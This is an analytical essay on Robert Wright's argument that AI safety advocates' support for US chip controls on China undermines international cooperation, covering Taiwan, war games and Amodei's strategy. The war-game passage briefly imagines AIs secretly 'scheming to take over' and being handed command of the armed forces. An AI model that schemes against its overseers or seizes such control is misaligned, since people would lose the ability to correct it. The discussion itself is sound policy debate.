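# Robert Wright's challenge to the AI safety community's alliance with China hawks

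## Whom Wright criticises, and whether the description fits

The American journalist Robert Wright argues that most people who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence have become China hawks, people who favour confronting or containing China. He thinks this undermines the international cooperation needed to prevent the catastrophe they fear. He criticises the AI safety community, which consists of researchers, advocates, funders and writers whose main concern is large-scale harm from advanced AI, including a loss of human control over it. Much of its money and many of its staff come from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

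The quarrel is mostly about American restrictions, in place since October 2022, on sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Wright calls these controls the "chip war". Developers need these chips for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.

### Wright and his writings on AI

Wright has worked for The New Republic, Time and The Atlantic, and now publishes the NonZero newsletter and podcast. The name comes from his 2000 book *Nonzero*, which explains much of human history through non-zero-sum games, situations in which both sides can gain or both can lose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*, traces his alarm about the technology to 2023, when he was under contract for a book on cognitive empathy, his term for understanding how another party sees things without having to share its feelings or approve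 of it. Wright gave GPT-4 an elaborate story about a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel. It answered in one word, "schadenfreude". He had already interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known predictors of AI doom, in 2010, as he recalls in The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*.

In June 2023 Wright published an essay on AI and China that also ran in The Washington Post. In *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (2023), he asked for a change as large as the one George Kennan set off in 1947 with his article on containing the Soviet Union. But Wright wanted the United States to engage China rather than contain it, and to draw it into a joint effort to guide the technology.

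Wright turned his criticism to the safety-minded in November 2024, with "AI Surrenders to the Military-Industrial Complex". Meta and Anthropic, a company with a reputation for caution, had decided to do business with the US military, and Wright was interested in the fact that anyone found this surprising. He told the podcaster Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* that people had inferred from Anthropic's worries about safety that the company was generally dovish, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently supported the chip controls in a long essay. Wright and Labenz (2024) also released the conversation on Wright's own podcast on 27 November as *AI and the China Question*, with a chapter titled "Why so many China hawks in the AI community?"

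Wright made the charge in its most general form in *The China Chip Rorschach Test*, published in NonZero Newsletter in mid-December 2025. He wrote two more pieces in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. In *The future arrived this week* (2026), he took Mythos as a sign that no nation can govern AI alone. Two weeks later, in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* (2026), he criticised the foreign policy establishment, complaining that two former Biden officials had spent a whole podcast episode on Mythos without mentioning the possibility of an international agreement. Simon & Schuster published his book *The God Test: Artificial Intelligence and Our Coming Cosmic Reckoning* on 23 June 2026.

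### The four factions

Wright wrote his December 2025 essay in response to the Trump administration's decision to let China buy the H200, an advanced AI chip from the American company Nvidia, though considerable restrictions stayed in force. He sorted elite opinion about AI by how people reacted to the decision.

Wright calls the first group carefree accelerationists. They think AI should advance as fast as possible, and their most influential member, the White House adviser David Sacks, helped push the new policy through. The second group, the China-hawk accelerationists, also want AI to advance quickly, but they opposed the sale because they believe America must win a technological race with China. Wright defines the third group, the AI safety community, broadly enough to include both people who fear an AI takeover and people who fear a pandemic from a bioweapon designed with AI's help.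 He calls the remaining group "all the other China hawks". They hold various views on regulation, but they support the controls and accept that there is a race to win.

Wright says that safety people "tend overwhelmingly to be China hawks", at least in the sense that they favour the chip restrictions and worry about how the race will turn out. His example is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and thought the H200 decision gave away much of America's edge. Wright ends by doubting that the world would be much safer if a typical member of the safety community took Trump's place.

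The qualified claim is not enough to support that last remark. Wright grants in the NonZero Newsletter essay that selling H200s to China will probably speed up AI development, so anyone who wants AI to go slower has a reason to oppose the sale that has nothing to do with American supremacy. Worry about the outcome of the race is an even looser test, since a person may expect the race to end badly for everybody.

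People can also support the controls and want a treaty. Wright's preferred bargain is for Washington to offer to relax the controls to the extent that China helps build a framework for cooperation on AI. Washington can make that offer only while it still has controls to relax. Someone who wanted to keep them until Beijing signed would count as a hawk by Wright's definition but would share most of his programme.

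The label fits Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, only loosely. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. All three support the chip restrictions, as Wright notes in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*. But they also warn that a country close to clear dominance in AI would invite sabotage or worse from its rival, and they hope this threat will deter countries from seeking such dominance. Wright doubts that the arrangement would be stable, but they are not asking America to win at all costs.

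Wright draws one distinction among people who invoke China. In Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), *"The God Test": AI as Cosmic Reckoning*, he told the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that some people in Silicon Valley use "but China" merely as a convenient argument against regulation, whereas Amodei sincerely believes in a contest between democracies and autocracies. Most safety advocates want regulation and have no use for that argument, so any who are hawks are presumably sincere.

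### How hawkish is the community?

No survey appears to have asked people in AI safety about the chip controls. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70% leaned left, 68.8% were men, and the average age was 32.4. Their left-leaning politics are weak evidence of their views on China policy, because both American parties want to get ahead of Beijing.

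The closest thing to a head count is Labenz's impression from The Curve, a Berkeley conference for people from AI safety groups, universities, industry and the national security world. He had just returned from it when he spoke to Wright in November 2024. He thought large majorities of both the safety people and the national security people supported the chip controls, and only a minority seemed to share his and Wright's worries about how the policy might backfire. He had also played in a war game there, set in 2027, in which the United States and China went to war even though the AIs were relatively benign.

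Labenz said he had no polling data. The organisers had also set out to mix the two camps, so the safety people who came may have cared more about security policy than those who did not attend. Like Wright, Labenz was estimating support for the controls, so his estimate doesn't show how many of the same people would have welcomed a deal with China.

A harsher version of the charge appeared in the socialist magazine Jacobin in February 2024. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* traces the October 2022 export controls to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that took money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes. Senior White House figures in a position to shape the controls were CSET members or alumni, and they had written and spoken at length about using export rules to hold back Chinese AI.

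This is decent evidence that a small and well-placed group with EA ties argued for the policy. It is weaker evidence about who decided the contents of the rules, and almost none about the rank and file. Not all the advocates rejected cooperation with China. In Senate testimony in March 2021, Saif Khan, a CSET alumnus who later worked on the National Security Council, urged senators to back chip controls and also recommended looking for ways to collaborate with China and avoid a race to the bottom.

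Effective altruists disagree about how hawkish their movement is. Some have heard second-hand that its policy staff in Washington were hawkish for years, though one person who repeated this thought it about 50% likely to be true. Others insist that the overwhelming majority of effective altruists in AI safety think arms races are bad and fear misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) more than they fear Beijing. Still others remember the need to beat China as the mainstream view just before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and think it has lost ground since. These accounts could all be roughly right if policy staff and company leaders are hawkish while most other members oppose racing. In that case, Wright's "overwhelmingly" is too strong for the community as a whole, though it may describe the members with the most influence on policy.

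People within the AI safety community have made complaints much like Wright's. In 2023 an AI safety researcher wrote to the Center for AI Safety to object to a newsletter item about the United States and China competing for chips. The researcher pointed out that the competitors are mostly companies, and that Google has more reason to care about Microsoft's supply than about Alibaba's. The researcher argued that describing the competition as one between two nations encourages people to think in terms of us and them, and to overlook outcomes that would be good for both countries.

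Some campaigners do not resemble Wright's portrait. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. In "Is Anthropic Misanthropic?", an episode of Wright's podcast (Bloggingheads.tv, 2026), she argues for naming and shaming people who fuel an AI race whose dangers they understand. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, says much the same as Wright about the race. He sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a political fundraising committee that supports limits on AI, and he wants Washington and Beijing to treat AI safety as a shared priority. The editor of the AI newsletter Transformer agreed with Wright in April 2026 that AI demands international governance. None of these statements is about chips, so any of the three people might still count as a hawk under Wright's weak test, but the statements are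 hard to reconcile with a community that puts winning first.

Critics on the right accuse effective altruists of the opposite fault, holding America back. In the Stanford Review article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, and Forlini quotes one of its under secretaries calling the movement's ideology "dangerous".

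The accusations from left and right can both be partly true, because a person may want to deny chips to China and also slow American companies. People who want both disagree with the Trump administration on each point, since it has loosened the chip limits and resisted regulation at home. That is an odd position for a movement supposedly allied with Washington's hawks, but it doesn't answer Wright's complaint about the controls themselves.

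### Why safety people might lean this way

When Wright asked Labenz how China hawkism had become so dominant, Labenz admitted he did not really know. He had heard a theory that the two parties in Washington try to deny each other victories, so a proposal moves only if its backers can present it as a way to get ahead of China. When Wright asked which proposals he meant, Labenz mentioned crumbling roads and bridges and America's lack of advanced chip factories. Neither example is an AI safety measure, so the theory does not yet explain what safety advocates gained by the bargain. It better explains how individuals adapt. A policy adviser who says that AI will soon be immensely powerful, but that there is no hurry to get there before China, will find few listeners in Washington. Some effective altruists think their colleagues took up hawkish views after working there for a while.

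Wright's own explanation starts with beliefs about the technology. Many people in AI circles expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work, within years. Some expect a takeoff to follow, in which AI speeds up its own improvement and capabilities rise very fast. A lead of a few months could then grow into a decisive strategic advantage, enough to impose terms on every rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Anyone who accepts this argument will care a great deal about who builds AGI first.

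Labenz found less agreement at The Curve than this explanation requires. Nobody there dismissed a takeoff, but some thought it overwhelmingly likely and others thought it improbable. He could not see why any of these views led directly to support for the chip controls. The need for compute may partly explain the link. As Labenz noted, even an AI full of new ideas would have to test them by training models on a limited supply of chips. If chips limit how fast AI improves, a government that controls them can slow a rival down, which makes the controls attractive both to people who expect gradual progress and to people who expect an explosion.

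Wright also suspects a political motive. Silicon Valley has many libertarians, and he can imagine them fearing that if China wins, it will impose its values on them and take away their freedom. He thinks they misread Beijing's aims. Labenz agreed that this fear was common in Silicon Valley, though he was a little less confident about this than about his other impressions. The fear may well explain the views of some founders and investors, but it fits effective altruists less well, since seven in ten of them lean left.

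## Wright's argument that rivalry with China defeats the purpose of AI safety

Whatever draws safety people towards hawkish views, Wright thinks those views work against the goals of AI safety. His argument, as he makes it in the December 2025 NonZero Newsletter essay and in interviews, has four premises:

1. The dangers that the AI safety community fears most cross borders.
2. Domestic rules therefore can't keep any country safe. Countries need to cooperate closely enough for it to count as international governance.
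3. Countries that put winning a struggle for supremacy first are unlikely to cooperate that closely.
4. The struggle also speeds up AI development, makes each side less open about what it is doing, and raises the risk of war.

Wright concludes that people who fear these dangers should try to wind the struggle down instead of trying to win it.

### Where a safety-minded hawk could disagree

Few people in AI safety would dispute the empirical claim that the dangers cross borders. Wright's main example is a pandemic. Even if American regulators stopped everyone in the United States from building a bioweapon with AI's help, Americans could still die of a disease that someone built in a laxer country. In Rozenshtein and Wright's *Scaling Laws* conversation (2026), he added the example of a hacking program that spreads from country to country and wrecks infrastructure.

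The claim that only international governance can deal with such dangers is more a matter of judgement. A hawk could answer that a country far enough ahead in AI could build better defences or make everyone else accept its safety rules. A more modest hawk might settle for a few narrow agreements between rivals. Wright accepts that Washington and Beijing can reach some deals while relations are tense, but he doubts these would be enough, because each country will need to know that nobody elsewhere is building certain kinds of AI, which is much harder to check than a stock of nuclear weapons.

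So Wright also wants what he calls "organic transparency", the knowledge countries gain about each other when their scientists, business people and performers mix. In the June 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he said that Americans could be pretty sure during the Cold War that France and England were not up to anything deeply anti-American, partly because so many people travelled and did business between those countries and the US. Such contact would probably reveal a change in China's general intentions, but it is much less likely to reveal what is being trained in one guarded data centre.

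Hawks can most easily dispute Wright's claim that a struggle for supremacy prevents cooperation. Rozenshtein pointed out to Wright that even the most extreme China hawks would like to cooperate with Beijing, but compete because they have concluded that they can't. If they are right, Wright has mistaken an effect for a cause. Wright thinks the hostility comes partly from biases that people can learn to correct. Each can find some support in the record. Labenz noted in the November 2024 episode of The Cognitive Revolution that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. The agreement came two years after the chip controls began. Labenz was glad of it but called it the absolute minimum one could hope for.

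Wright argues that companies in a race will feel pressure to release models without adequate safety tests, and that politicians will resist any regulation that might slow them down. He would worry about the speed of AI development even if nobody feared an AI takeover, because sudden changes to jobs, families and politics could destabilise American society. He thinks an authoritarian could most easily take power at home during such disorder, which is the sort of outcome that supporters of the race hope to avoid. A hawk can accept all of this and still back the chip controls as a way to slow AI development. Wright's concerns about speed therefore make a better case against racing than against the controls. He relies much more on the controls when he argues about war.

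### How the controls could make war over Taiwan more likely

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips. Taiwan's leaders sometimes describe American and Chinese dependence on the island's chips as a "silicon shield" that deters invasion. The think tank Defense Priorities treats this claim sceptically in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024).

Wright thinks the shield used to work. Until a few years ago, both Chinese and Western customers got AI chips from TSMC. A war would have shut down the factories, since American forces might have bombed them as they retreated, or the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines might have stopped supporting them. Both powers would have lost their supply, which Wright compares to mutually assured destruction. Now that the controls have cut China off from the best chips, it has less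 to lose from a war.

Wright imagines Chinese leaders weighing an invasion every year and caring less about TSMC each time, especially if their own chip industry improves. He thinks China could also blow up the factories in frustration, though he isn't predicting it. A belief in imminent takeoff would give Chinese leaders a further motive, and Wright told Labenz that "you can't argue with the game theory here." If they expected chips from Taiwan to bring the United States overwhelming power within a year or two, they would want the factories disabled as soon as possible.

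A small example shows how the calculation works. All the numbers are invented, and a positive total means that invasion looks worthwhile to Beijing.

| | Both powers buy from TSMC | Controls in force | Controls in force and Beijing expects a takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of gaining Taiwan | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Sanctions, casualties and other costs | −90 | −90 | −90 |
| Chips that China loses | −30 | −15 | −15 |
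| Benefit of cutting off America's chips | 0 | 0 | +30 |
| Total | −20 | −5 | +25 |

The controls cover only advanced chips, so China still loses some chips in the second and third columns. Labenz mentioned that a single car can contain thousands of chips, and many ordinary chips also come from Taiwan.

The controls bring the total closer to zero, and the belief in takeoff pushes it above zero. But if the other costs are 150 instead of 90, the totals become −80, −65 and −35, and invasion is a bad idea in all three cases. Wright is right that the controls make invasion more attractive, but he can't use game theory to determine by how much, and a hawk would dispute the size of the effect.

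Wright's assumption that China could not capture the factories and run them is fairly safe. In Quartz's *The U.S. and China are in a 'new Cold War'*, the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch lists ways to keep an invader from using TSMC's plants, including sabotaging them, ending maintenance, and halting sales of equipment and chemicals. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan could credibly threaten to destroy its own factories. Wright's assumption doesn't depend on that threat, because foreign suppliers could stop the machines by withdrawing their support.

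Labenz relayed an answer to the takeoff part of the argument that Zvi Mowshowitz had given him in an earlier conversation, not in reply to Wright. Mowshowitz had asked why TSMC would still be there if Chinese leaders believed what Western AI leaders believe about how soon AGI will arrive. His explanation was that Chinese leaders don't yet believe it in their gut.

Wright responded that China had many other reasons not to invade, including geopolitical ones and the many sanctions it would face when its economy was already in trouble. He also suspected that Chinese leaders were only starting to take American talk of takeoff seriously, since Amodei's essay was just two months old.

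Both explanations could be true, but they affect Wright's argument differently. If disbelief protects TSMC, American speeches about a decisive lead in AI endanger Taiwan, and Mowshowitz has conceded much of Wright's point. If sanctions and a weak economy protect it, Taiwan is safer, but chips matter less to Beijing's decision than Wright suggests.

Specialists tend to think other things matter more. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) expect politics to remain the main factor, because the Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on eventually resolving Taiwan's status. They also mention China's fragile economy and doubts about the readiness of its army, which has had corruption scandals and has little combat experience. They think it debatable whether Xi believes AGI is near, and note that China seems more interested in applying AI in areas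 such as robotics.

But they agree with Wright that the controls have weakened the shield, and that fear of falling irrevocably behind could tempt China to act. They add that the temptation is greatest in the next few years, because an attack would do less damage to American AI once the United States depends less on Taiwan's chip industry. TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona, but the United States is unlikely to achieve much independence from Taiwan before 2030. Xi has ordered the army to be able to invade by 2027.

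Wright has complained for years that the foreign policy establishment hardly discusses any of this, most directly in *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China* (2025). The complaint had become less fair by that August, because Bresnick and Powers-Riggs had published their article in Lawfare, which many national security lawyers and officials read. Bresnick also works at CSET, the think tank that Jacobin linked to the original controls.

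### The war game

The war game that Labenz joined at The Curve ended in the kind of war that Wright fears. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, helped organise it. In the game, AI could do the work of an ordinary office employee at the start of 2027 and was more powerful than humans by the end of the year. Players represented the president, Congress, OpenAI and its American competitors. Another player represented the AIs and secretly rolled dice to determine whether they were benevolent or scheming to take over. Labenz played the safety teams, the public and the press. China stayed slightly behind throughout, partly because it had fewer chips.

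Labenz demanded speed limits on AI development, and the player running OpenAI refused because China would win. Some of Labenz's safety staff then resigned and went to Congress, which formed a committee that did little. He had the public respond with mass protests and bombings of data centres. Meanwhile the Chinese government saw that it might soon have no options left, and fighting broke out over Taiwan. Labenz compared China's position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, when it had lost its oil supply.

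The players estimated the odds of important events, and dice rolls decided the outcomes. They gave the United States a roughly even chance of winning the war. Ships sank and the chip factories went offline. The president then handed the armed forces over to the AI, which did well enough to convince everyone that China would lose if the fighting continued. China accepted a face-saving peace instead of using its nuclear weapons. The players learned that the AI was benign only after the peace.

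The exercise is weak evidence about the real world. It lasted four hours, and the organisers had built both the rapid takeoff and China's shortage of chips into the scenario. The players guessed the odds themselves, and a different roll of the dice might have changed the outcome. Still, their guesses give some reason to doubt that an American lead would make China back down, because the players knew the United States was ahead but thought it might well lose.

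### AI hacking and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In April 2026, Wright wrote about a more immediate danger, raised by Mythos. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had suggested that the United States and China deal with AI hacking through dialogue. Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, dismissed the idea. He said that states will always want to hack each other and read each other's secrets, and that this was nothing like a pandemic, which threatens everyone.

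"Actually, this is like a global pandemic," Wright answered. A terrorist group might get hold of self-copying AI hackers, which could destroy communications, energy or financial systems in many countries. Or one superpower might mistake a computer failure for the start of an attack and hit back in panic. Both superpowers would lose in either case, so both have a selfish reason to cooperate.

Schneider is probably right about espionage, which neither government is likely to give up. But Wright is talking about accidents and about attackers who belong to neither side. Two governments that spy on each other could still agree to keep self-replicating hackers out of other people's hands, or to call each other before retaliating.

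The two former Biden officials whom Wright criticised for ignoring such agreements had little faith even in informal norms. Ben Buchanan, who had advised the White House on AI, doubted that international norms would save anyone once AI could help people build bioweapons. Michael Sulmeyer, who had run cyber policy at the Pentagon, wondered whether it was already too late for norms. Both wanted to build on America's lead, and their former colleague Chris McGuire wanted even tighter chip controls. Wright warned that if McGuire got his way and America kept or extended its estimated seven-month lead as AI came close to conferring utter dominance, China would have a growing incentive to strike first, perhaps at Taiwan. Hendrycks and his co-authors had given the same warning.

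Wright's model for restraint is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Richard Nixon signed with the Soviet Union in 1972. Missile defences could make war more likely, because each superpower was deterred by the other's ability to retaliate. A country that could block retaliation might risk a first strike, and its rival might attack before the defences were ready. Nixon accepted that America would remain vulnerable so long as the Soviet Union verifiably remained vulnerable too. Wright thinks holding back on powerful AI could make America safer for similar reasons.

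The treaty also raises a problem for Wright. Nixon reached it with an adversary during the Cold War, which suggests that rivals can make serious agreements without becoming friends first. Wright can reply that AI needs much deeper cooperation than missile defence did, and he admits the problem is harder. For example, cyberattacks often have no clear origin, so the threat of retaliation deters them less.

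Another difference, according to Finite Ape's review of *The God Test*, is that nuclear weapons are mainly useful as a deterrent or in a war, whereas AI immediately benefits the companies and states that have it. A country that secretly broke an agreement on AI would therefore profit even in peacetime. A reviewer in The New Republic objects that more than 80 years of nuclear danger have made humanity neither wiser nor more cooperative. The treaty is at least a partial exception.

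### Cognitive empathy

The podcaster Kaiser Kuo, in *But China!*, told his listeners that China is more central to Wright's *The God Test* than many readers will expect. Wright thinks the main obstacle to cooperation is psychological, and he spends more of the book on psychology than on policy. He wants Americans to practise cognitive empathy towards the Chinese. His model is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he thinks Kennedy and Khrushchev resolved by seeing the situation from each other's side.

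Americans usually think of the chip controls and their support for Taiwan as defensive. Wright says many Chinese people believe America simply wants to keep their country down. Each side takes the other's precautions as threats and responds with precautions of its own, a pattern he thinks contributed to the First World War. Wright thinks Americans could predict China's reactions better if they knew how China sees America.

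Wright was exasperated, for instance, when Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, said Trump should have used his Beijing summit to complain about China's bullying of its neighbours at sea. Wright thought the Chinese would have laughed, because the United States had recently invaded Venezuela.

Wright's view that Silicon Valley misreads Beijing's aims comes from the same exercise. He sees no good evidence that China wants to impose its system on other countries, and thinks Americans are partly projecting their own habits. He told Rozenshtein that a Martian would notice that China had not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States had done so at least once per president on average. Wright would like neither country to dominate. His comparison is a fair challenge to people who treat China's ambitions as obvious, but it is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders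 would behave with a decisive advantage, because they have never had one.

Wright also worries that Anthropic's hostility to China could lead it to train an AI with false beliefs about Chinese behaviour. In *The God Test* (2026), Bayesian Investor doubts that the company thinks in such tribal terms when it trains its models, but is more concerned about its policy advice to government. Bayesian Investor also wishes Wright had gone into some detail about which policies to adopt, and Finite Ape finds little in the book beyond a call to slow down and cooperate.

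### The bargain Wright proposes

In the NonZero Newsletter essay, Wright complains that supporters of the controls become vague when he asks how America should use the advantage it gains. His own answer is to trade the controls for Chinese help with international rules.

Wright would calm the dispute over Taiwan first. Under the plan he described to Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, the American president would ask Xi to promise not to invade Taiwan or stage confrontational military displays near it for the rest of the president's term. In exchange, the United States would send Taiwan no more weapons, and the president would try to prevent visits like Nancy Pelosi's as speaker of the House. Washington would also stop lecturing China about human rights and stop imposing sanctions over them. Wright calls the treatment of the Uyghurs horrible but thinks such sanctions almost always fail or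 backfire.

The two governments could then turn to AI and eventually let inspectors into each other's data centres and exchange reliable information. Wright prefers to call this global governance rather than world government, because he wants power over AI to stay as decentralised as possible. He thinks the United States and China could do much of this governing between themselves. He said that if China refused, America would at least have tried.

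Wright told Lichtenberg that by June 2026 he saw some grounds for hope in the renewed dialogue between the United States and China on AI safety, and in the Trump administration's decision to start reviewing powerful models after mocking the idea under Biden.

The plan fits awkwardly with his argument about Taiwan. If the controls make an invasion more likely, America has a reason to drop them now, but the bargain requires America to keep them until China has given something in return. Settling Taiwan first would help, because China's promise not to invade would cover the period of negotiation. But the promise would expire, and by then Taiwan would have gone several years without new American weapons. Exchanging chips for rules carries a similar risk, since America could not take back chips already sold if China stopped cooperating. The two governments would probably have to proceed in small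 steps.

Wright's bargain would also need American policy to stay steady for longer than it usually does. He objects to Aschenbrenner's plan to win the race and then treat China generously because a country with a new president every four years can't be relied on to follow a single strategy. Chinese negotiators could raise the same objection to his bargain.

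## The case for keeping a lead over China, and the replies Wright received

Dario Amodei, Zvi Mowshowitz and the blogger Scott Alexander all argued for an American lead independently of Wright. The direct replies came from people who talked to him on podcasts or reviewed his book, and most doubted that his alternative could work.

### A lead as time to slow down

One of Amodei's arguments for the chip controls starts from a goal he shares with Wright, slower AI development. Amodei has said he would like five to ten more years before AGI. He thinks American companies can't take that time now, because adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* quotes him as saying that if China couldn't get the chips, the competition would be "between me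 and Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

The argument depends on China being unable to catch up without American chips. Amodei told Bloomberg at Davos that the United States was many years ahead in chipmaking, and compared letting Nvidia supply China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Semafor, *Anthropic*, 2026). Testifying in the Senate for Amodei's company, Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. A 2026 Anthropic policy paper argues that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape its rules. According to The Decoder, the paper cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

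Yet Chinese developers remain close to the frontier. Anthropic blames this partly on smuggled chips and on Chinese use of American compute in foreign data centres. America's huge lead in hardware has so far produced a much smaller lead in models. If that lead is seven months, the estimate Wright used in April 2026, American companies could stop for at most seven months before China drew level. Amodei would have to wait for tighter controls to widen the gap before he could have much of a slowdown, and Wright's fears about Taiwan would be most serious during that wait.

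American companies also compete with one another. Wright pointed out in early 2026 that Anthropic had given up the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise not to release powerful models until it had adequate safety measures. Its chief scientist explained that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and he didn't say the competitors were Chinese. Amodei's argument is stronger if Washington imposes the slowdown. If China were too far behind to compete, a single government would have authority over nearly all the companies that mattered and could slow them down without a treaty.

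Some people in AI safety hold almost the same position but would try to negotiate with China first and deny it chips only if that failed. This is close to the bargain Wright proposes.

### What Amodei would offer China

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed a different use for a lead. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority through export controls and advanced AI. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The coalition would win over more countries and isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off giving up competition with the democracies in exchange for a share of AI's benefits.

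Amodei repeated the case for a lead in a January 2025 Wall Street Journal article written with Matt Pottinger, a former Trump official and well-known China hawk. Amodei (2025) urged the incoming administration to establish a historic advantage for the free world, and predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering.

Wright read the passage about the bargain aloud to Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution and asked what it would mean for China to give up competing with democracies. He supposed that China could still compete economically, but Amodei hadn't said so. Labenz couldn't tell whether the Chinese regime would survive the deal. Labenz admired the first half of the essay, which he thought might be the best recent account of what AI could do for people. The part on geopolitics was much shorter, and it seemed to him to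 be a technologist's simple answer to a problem that may not have a simple answer.

The missing terms matter because Chinese leaders who expected to stay in power might accept an unequal deal, while leaders who expected to lose everything would have little reason not to fight. Wright's language about the plan has become harsher. In early 2026 many people admired Amodei for refusing to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models without explicit guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In the NonZero Newsletter, Wright credited him with courage but called his China strategy "completely bonkers", saying it could get American data centres bombed and Taiwan invaded. A reader replied that arms races are real and that a rival will sometimes build a technology if you don't. This is a reasonable defence of Amodei's decision to build powerful AI, but it leaves open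 what he should offer China afterwards.

Amodei's two uses for a lead also conflict. Each month that American companies go slowly reduces the lead that the democracies would need to dictate terms. He could have both only if the lead were very large or kept growing.

Wright and Labenz understood Amodei differently on how suddenly AI would advance. Wright told Rozenshtein that Amodei fully accepts the argument that a short lead becomes overwhelming as AI approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Labenz thought the essay described something less sudden than Aschenbrenner's takeoff, perhaps lasting a few years. If Labenz is right, China would have less cause for a desperate strike, but a short lead would also give the US less of an advantage.

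### Mowshowitz and "supremacy"

Wright argued that Mowshowitz's fear of AI was incompatible with his devotion to American supremacy. Mowshowitz had opened his newsletter on the H200 decision by declaring that AI was vital to national security and would be "central to economic, military and strategic supremacy", whatever other dangers and opportunities it brought. In the NonZero Newsletter, Wright took this to mean that a person can consistently hold both positions, but he didn't see how. He reasoned that a country that depends on rapid AI progress to stay ahead of its rival can't also advance AI with great care, especially when the rival is responding in kind.

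Mowshowitz doesn't seem to have written a direct reply, though he publishes so much that a short one would be easy to miss. Seven months earlier, in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (Zvi, 2025), he attacked the Trump administration for scrapping a Biden-era rule on where American companies could sell AI chips. He complained that the government was determined to lose the race in the name of winning it, and said it should at least try to win. But he also wrote that he disagreed with putting victory over China ahead of humanity's survival and control of its own future.

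Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in the comments on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write. He asked why trying to win was the least anyone could do, when it seemed the opposite of what would promote international cooperation. He thought people in AI safety sometimes see that a situation is sliding towards a bad outcome and then get annoyed with anyone who doesn't go along with it.

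Another commenter, orthonormal, defended Mowshowitz by explaining the logic of his post. Mowshowitz was addressing people who believe that America should build superintelligence before China does. That belief implies that America should keep its best chips from China, yet many of them oppose the rules that would do this. Mowshowitz himself thinks nobody should build superintelligence soon. But he thinks his view also implies that China shouldn't get the chips, so he can argue for the rules from a premise he doesn't share.

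This defence answers Ngo and predates Wright's essay, but it fits the passage about supremacy fairly well. Mowshowitz wrote there that AI will be central to supremacy, which a person can believe without wanting any country to have supremacy. So Wright hasn't shown that Mowshowitz contradicts himself. But Ngo's worry still applies, because hawks who read that they should try harder to win may remember the advice and ignore the author's reservations about the race, and Chinese readers may do the same.

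The policy analyst Zilan Qian has made the related argument that Americans who call export controls "AI safety" make it harder to promote safety in China. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* rejects the main claim but concedes some of the criticism, and blames the trouble on how Americans talk about the controls.

Thane Ruthenis, who also commented on Mowshowitz's post, mentioned a reason for the controls unrelated to supremacy. If Western countries keep control of the chip supply, they could more easily ban dangerous AI research, or negotiate a ban with China, if they decided to. Ruthenis found this argument fairly solid but would still give up that control for a few more years before AGI. Wright could accept the argument too, since he wants to use the controls as leverage.

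### How much of the lead safety rules would cost

Mowshowitz believes that, at anything like the present level, more work on safety and security would help America win the race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimated what safety rules would cost. He took the race for granted and was answering the claim that regulation would hand victory to China, the "but China" argument that Wright also dislikes.

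Alexander starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in total compute, which he thinks amounts to a lead of one or two years. He then considers the main safety bills of the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help cause mass casualties. He estimates that testing would cost perhaps $25 million for a model that might cost $25 billion or more to train, or about 0.1%. People who worked at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring it closer to 1%. He allows another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and devices that reveal a chip's location.

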